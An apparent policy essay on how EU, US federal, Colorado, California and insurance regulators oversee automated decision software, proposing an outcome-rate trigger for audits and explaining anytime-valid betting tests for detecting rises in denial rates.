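The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to an essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent.

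Individual explanations can be accurate without revealing a shift in outcomes. The benefits office could truthfully tell each of the 2,600 people that their medical evidence did not meet the standard, without having to mention that it applied the standard more generously a year earlier. A consumer group that collected hundreds of these explanations might notice a new reason appearing often, but it would not know how many people the office had refused.

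Groups and regulators also have no right to see the outcome rates. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has let deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that it doesn't require them to look for bias. The same amendments let the EU's AI Office order companies to provide "explanations relating to" their AI systems, with fines for refusing, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This power isn't triggered by outcome rates, and it covers only the systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group and those that form part of very large online platforms.

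### Postponement and the exemption for existing systems

Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers the definition of high-risk systems and the duties of deployers in Article 26, but not Articles 72, 73 and 86, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring and incident rules as applicable since August 2, 2026.

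These articles probably bind few companies yet. The rules that decide which systems are high-risk have not taken effect, and the amendments exempt systems already in use. On a plain reading, the high-risk rules will never apply to hiring software launched in November 2027 unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to automate before the deadline, and they have no duty to record their earlier rates when they do. A trigger based on outcomes would not need such an exemption, because a company can count refusals without redesigning its software.

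### The memorandum for US federal agencies

The main federal rules for the government's own use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office, OMB, issued in April 2025. Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. According to Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says*, these include testing and an impact assessment before launch, then ongoing monitoring and periodic human review to detect harm. The memorandum covers AI that informs or influences a decision as well as AI that makes one, so it would apply to a tool that only prompts staff to refuse more often.

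An agency must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level". Each agency decides what level is appropriate, and OMB does not require a comparison with earlier human decisions. A federal benefits office whose refusals rose by half could therefore conclude that its software was performing well. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, the office must offer affected people a remedy or appeal and publish any exemption it grants itself. However, it doesn't have to publish or explain the rise in refusals.

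Agencies also decide which systems count as high-impact. They had until April 2026 to comply, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. FedScoop reported that some agencies then changed their labels. In April, the Department of Energy reclassified two systems, including Microsoft's Copilot assistants at a national laboratory, which exempted them from the risk requirements. That may well have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. The National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration were among the agencies that identified no high-impact uses. The Federation of American Scientists argues that leaving so much to individual agencies makes consistent implementation harder. A rule based on outcome rates would be less vulnerable to relabelling, as long as it covered all of an agency's decisions.

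### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The new law removes the original's requirement that deployers prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the impact assessments, a change that Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes to growing concern about overregulation. Those assessments would have been a natural place to record baseline outcome rates.

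Colorado's new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about people. A deployer must give notice that it uses such a tool, keep records for three years, explain decisions in plain language and offer human review, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. These records would be enough to compare one year with the next, but the law doesn't require that comparison. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state's Attorney General must adopt rules on the disclosures by the same date.

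California's Civil Rights Council instead applied the state's existing discrimination law to automated hiring tools, effective October 1, 2025. Its rules do not require employers to test their tools for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer did so. Employers must keep applications, selection criteria and data from the software for four years, so an employer that automates in 2027 should still have its applicants' records from 2024, when people made the decisions. The rules may unintentionally preserve a baseline for comparing outcomes before and after automation, but probably only someone who sues or investigates will use it.

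### The insurance regulators' bulletin and questionnaire

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state regulators, has a model bulletin on AI that 25 states had adopted by April 1, 2026, according to Kwei. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a governance programme, internal controls and oversight of software they buy. They should also be ready to give regulators information on request, though a request depends on the regulator already having a reason to ask.

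The NAIC has therefore drafted standard questions for regulators to use when examining an insurer's AI. Twelve states began testing them in March 2026, as Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues report in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. The pilot mainly assesses potential harm to consumers, including inaccuracy, discrimination, lack of transparency and privacy risks, according to Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*. Insurers objected to the plan in late 2025, and Hilton (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, expected it to need several more drafts. The company surveys ran until September 30, and the regulators planned to vote on a revised version in November, according to *NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot*, a post by Monitaur, which sells AI governance software.

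A regulator could turn these questions into something close to a trigger by asking for each system's launch date and its denial rates for the years before and after. Maryland is well placed to try this because it takes part in the pilot and already collects denial counts. A separate Maryland commission has proposed collecting data on all claims, including denied ones, which would make rates easier to calculate.

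### Objections to a general trigger

The Senate subcommittee's proposal to audit insurers whose denial rates jump would create a trigger only for Medicare Advantage. Extending it to all deployers of decision software would raise several objections, and the one that has recently persuaded legislators is the cost of compliance. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because late technical standards and slow national preparations had made the burden "heavier than expected". Many mid-sized companies have general record-keeping policies but can't prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. A monthly count of decisions and refusals is much simpler than such logs, and most organisations already have the figures. Most of the cost would come from explaining shifts, so setting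 a minimum number of cases for the trigger matters more than simplifying the form.

Companies may also object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The rates reveal almost nothing about how a model works, but a detailed account of why they changed might reveal more, such as a new cut-off that applicants could exploit. The regulator could publish the rates and keep the details confidential, but outsiders would then be unable to judge the explanations, as in Maryland.

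Small deployers are a harder case because they make too few decisions to show a shift. Suppose 500 small employers use the same hiring software, each with 40 applicants a year, and an update reduces the share who advance from 30% to 27%. Each employer will advance about one person fewer, which nobody would notice. Across all 20,000 applicants, the fall is 6.6 standard errors. It would make sense to exempt such employers and require the software's provider to pool their figures. Article 72 already allows deployers to send data to providers, but it does not specify that the data should include outcomes.

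The most serious objection to a trigger is that it could discourage the use of software that corrects past mistakes, because catching wrongful approvals also raises the refusal rate. A manager who expected months of questions might choose software that repeats the old errors. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes a related distinction between methods that detect any change and methods that detect only harmful ones, and notes that benign shifts should not lead to burdensome intervention.

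For refusals, however, telling the two apart usually takes the kind of blind before-and-after file review described earlier. A trigger could therefore work in stages. The deployer would first submit a short explanation and a review of a small sample. A full audit would follow only if the share of wrong decisions had grown. An office whose software was correcting mistakes could show this at the first stage. The trigger should also cover large falls in refusals, since software can approve people wrongly too.

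### Tests that allow constant checking

Newer statistical methods called anytime-valid tests let a regulator check as often as it likes without adding false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines the goal as a monitor whose chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long it runs. One way to build one is to treat the data as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

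Suppose an insurer has declared a denial rate of 10%, and a regulator wants to know if it rises to about 13%. The regulator starts with an imaginary $1 and stakes all of it on each decision in turn:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \begin{cases} q/p_0 & \text{if request } t \text{ is denied} \\[4pt] (1-q)/(1-p_0) & \text{if request } t \text{ is approved} \end{cases}$$

Here $W_t$ is the regulator's money after decision $t$, $p_0$ is the declared denial rate of 10%, and $q$ is the suspected denial rate of 13%. A denial multiplies the money by 1.3, and an approval multiplies it by about 0.967. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.9 × 0.967, which is 1, so the regulator can't expect to make money.

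By Ville's inequality, a player in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum. If the regulator raises an alarm when the money reaches $20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the regulator checks. The same limit holds if the true rate is below 10%, because the game is then unfavourable to the player. If 13 of every 100 requests are denied, $1 grows to about $1.59 after 100 decisions and reaches $20 after about 650.

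The drawback is slower detection when a rise comes late, because the money dwindles during a normal period. After 1,000 decisions with 100 denials, it is down to about 1.4 cents, and a rise to 13% would then take nearly 1,600 further decisions to detect. The chart used for English hospitals avoids this with a floor at zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm. A regulator interested in automation can reduce the delay by starting a new game on the day the software goes live. Each new game carries its own 5% risk of a false alarm, so the regulator shouldn't restart too often.

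*Who Drifted* (2026) compared the approach with common practice on AI systems graded by other AI models, where a change in scores may mean that either the system or the grader has changed. On data with no change, a rolling z-test, which repeats an ordinary significance test on the latest results, gave false alarms in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other. The betting test kept false alarms within its limit and detected the changes in the grader. An older method also kept false alarms low but caught one subtle change in only 8% of runs on the first dataset and 40% on the second. Regulators face a similar problem when physicians review denials, because physicians who become stricter may judge a larger share of denials wrong. Having them regularly reread some old files would show whether their standards had changed.

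Someone still has to choose which measure to bet on. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that a test finds a change quickly if its measure matches the change, and may barely detect it otherwise. A bet on an insurer's overall denial rate would have missed UnitedHealthcare's rise. The regulator could instead split the $1 equally among 100 types of service. For one service to bring the total to $20 by itself, its cent would have to grow 2,000-fold, which would take about 1,650 decisions instead of 650 at a 13% denial rate. The limit on false alarms would still cover all 100 services together.

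The guarantee also depends on assumptions that real data can break. The game above is fair only if each request has at most a 10% chance of denial, regardless of earlier outcomes. If a clinic omits the same form from ten requests and the insurer denies them in a row, the money grows almost fourteenfold. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested one family of these detectors on real streams of forecasts, and they gave alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold. It recommends reporting how often a monitor gives alarms on clean data and checking whether the data points depend on one another. A regulator could do both with an insurer's records from before it adopted the software.

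In that study, the automatic response to the alarms caused the damage. A law that made deployers switch off their software at every alarm could do similar harm, but a false alarm that leads only to a request for an explanation wastes some staff time.
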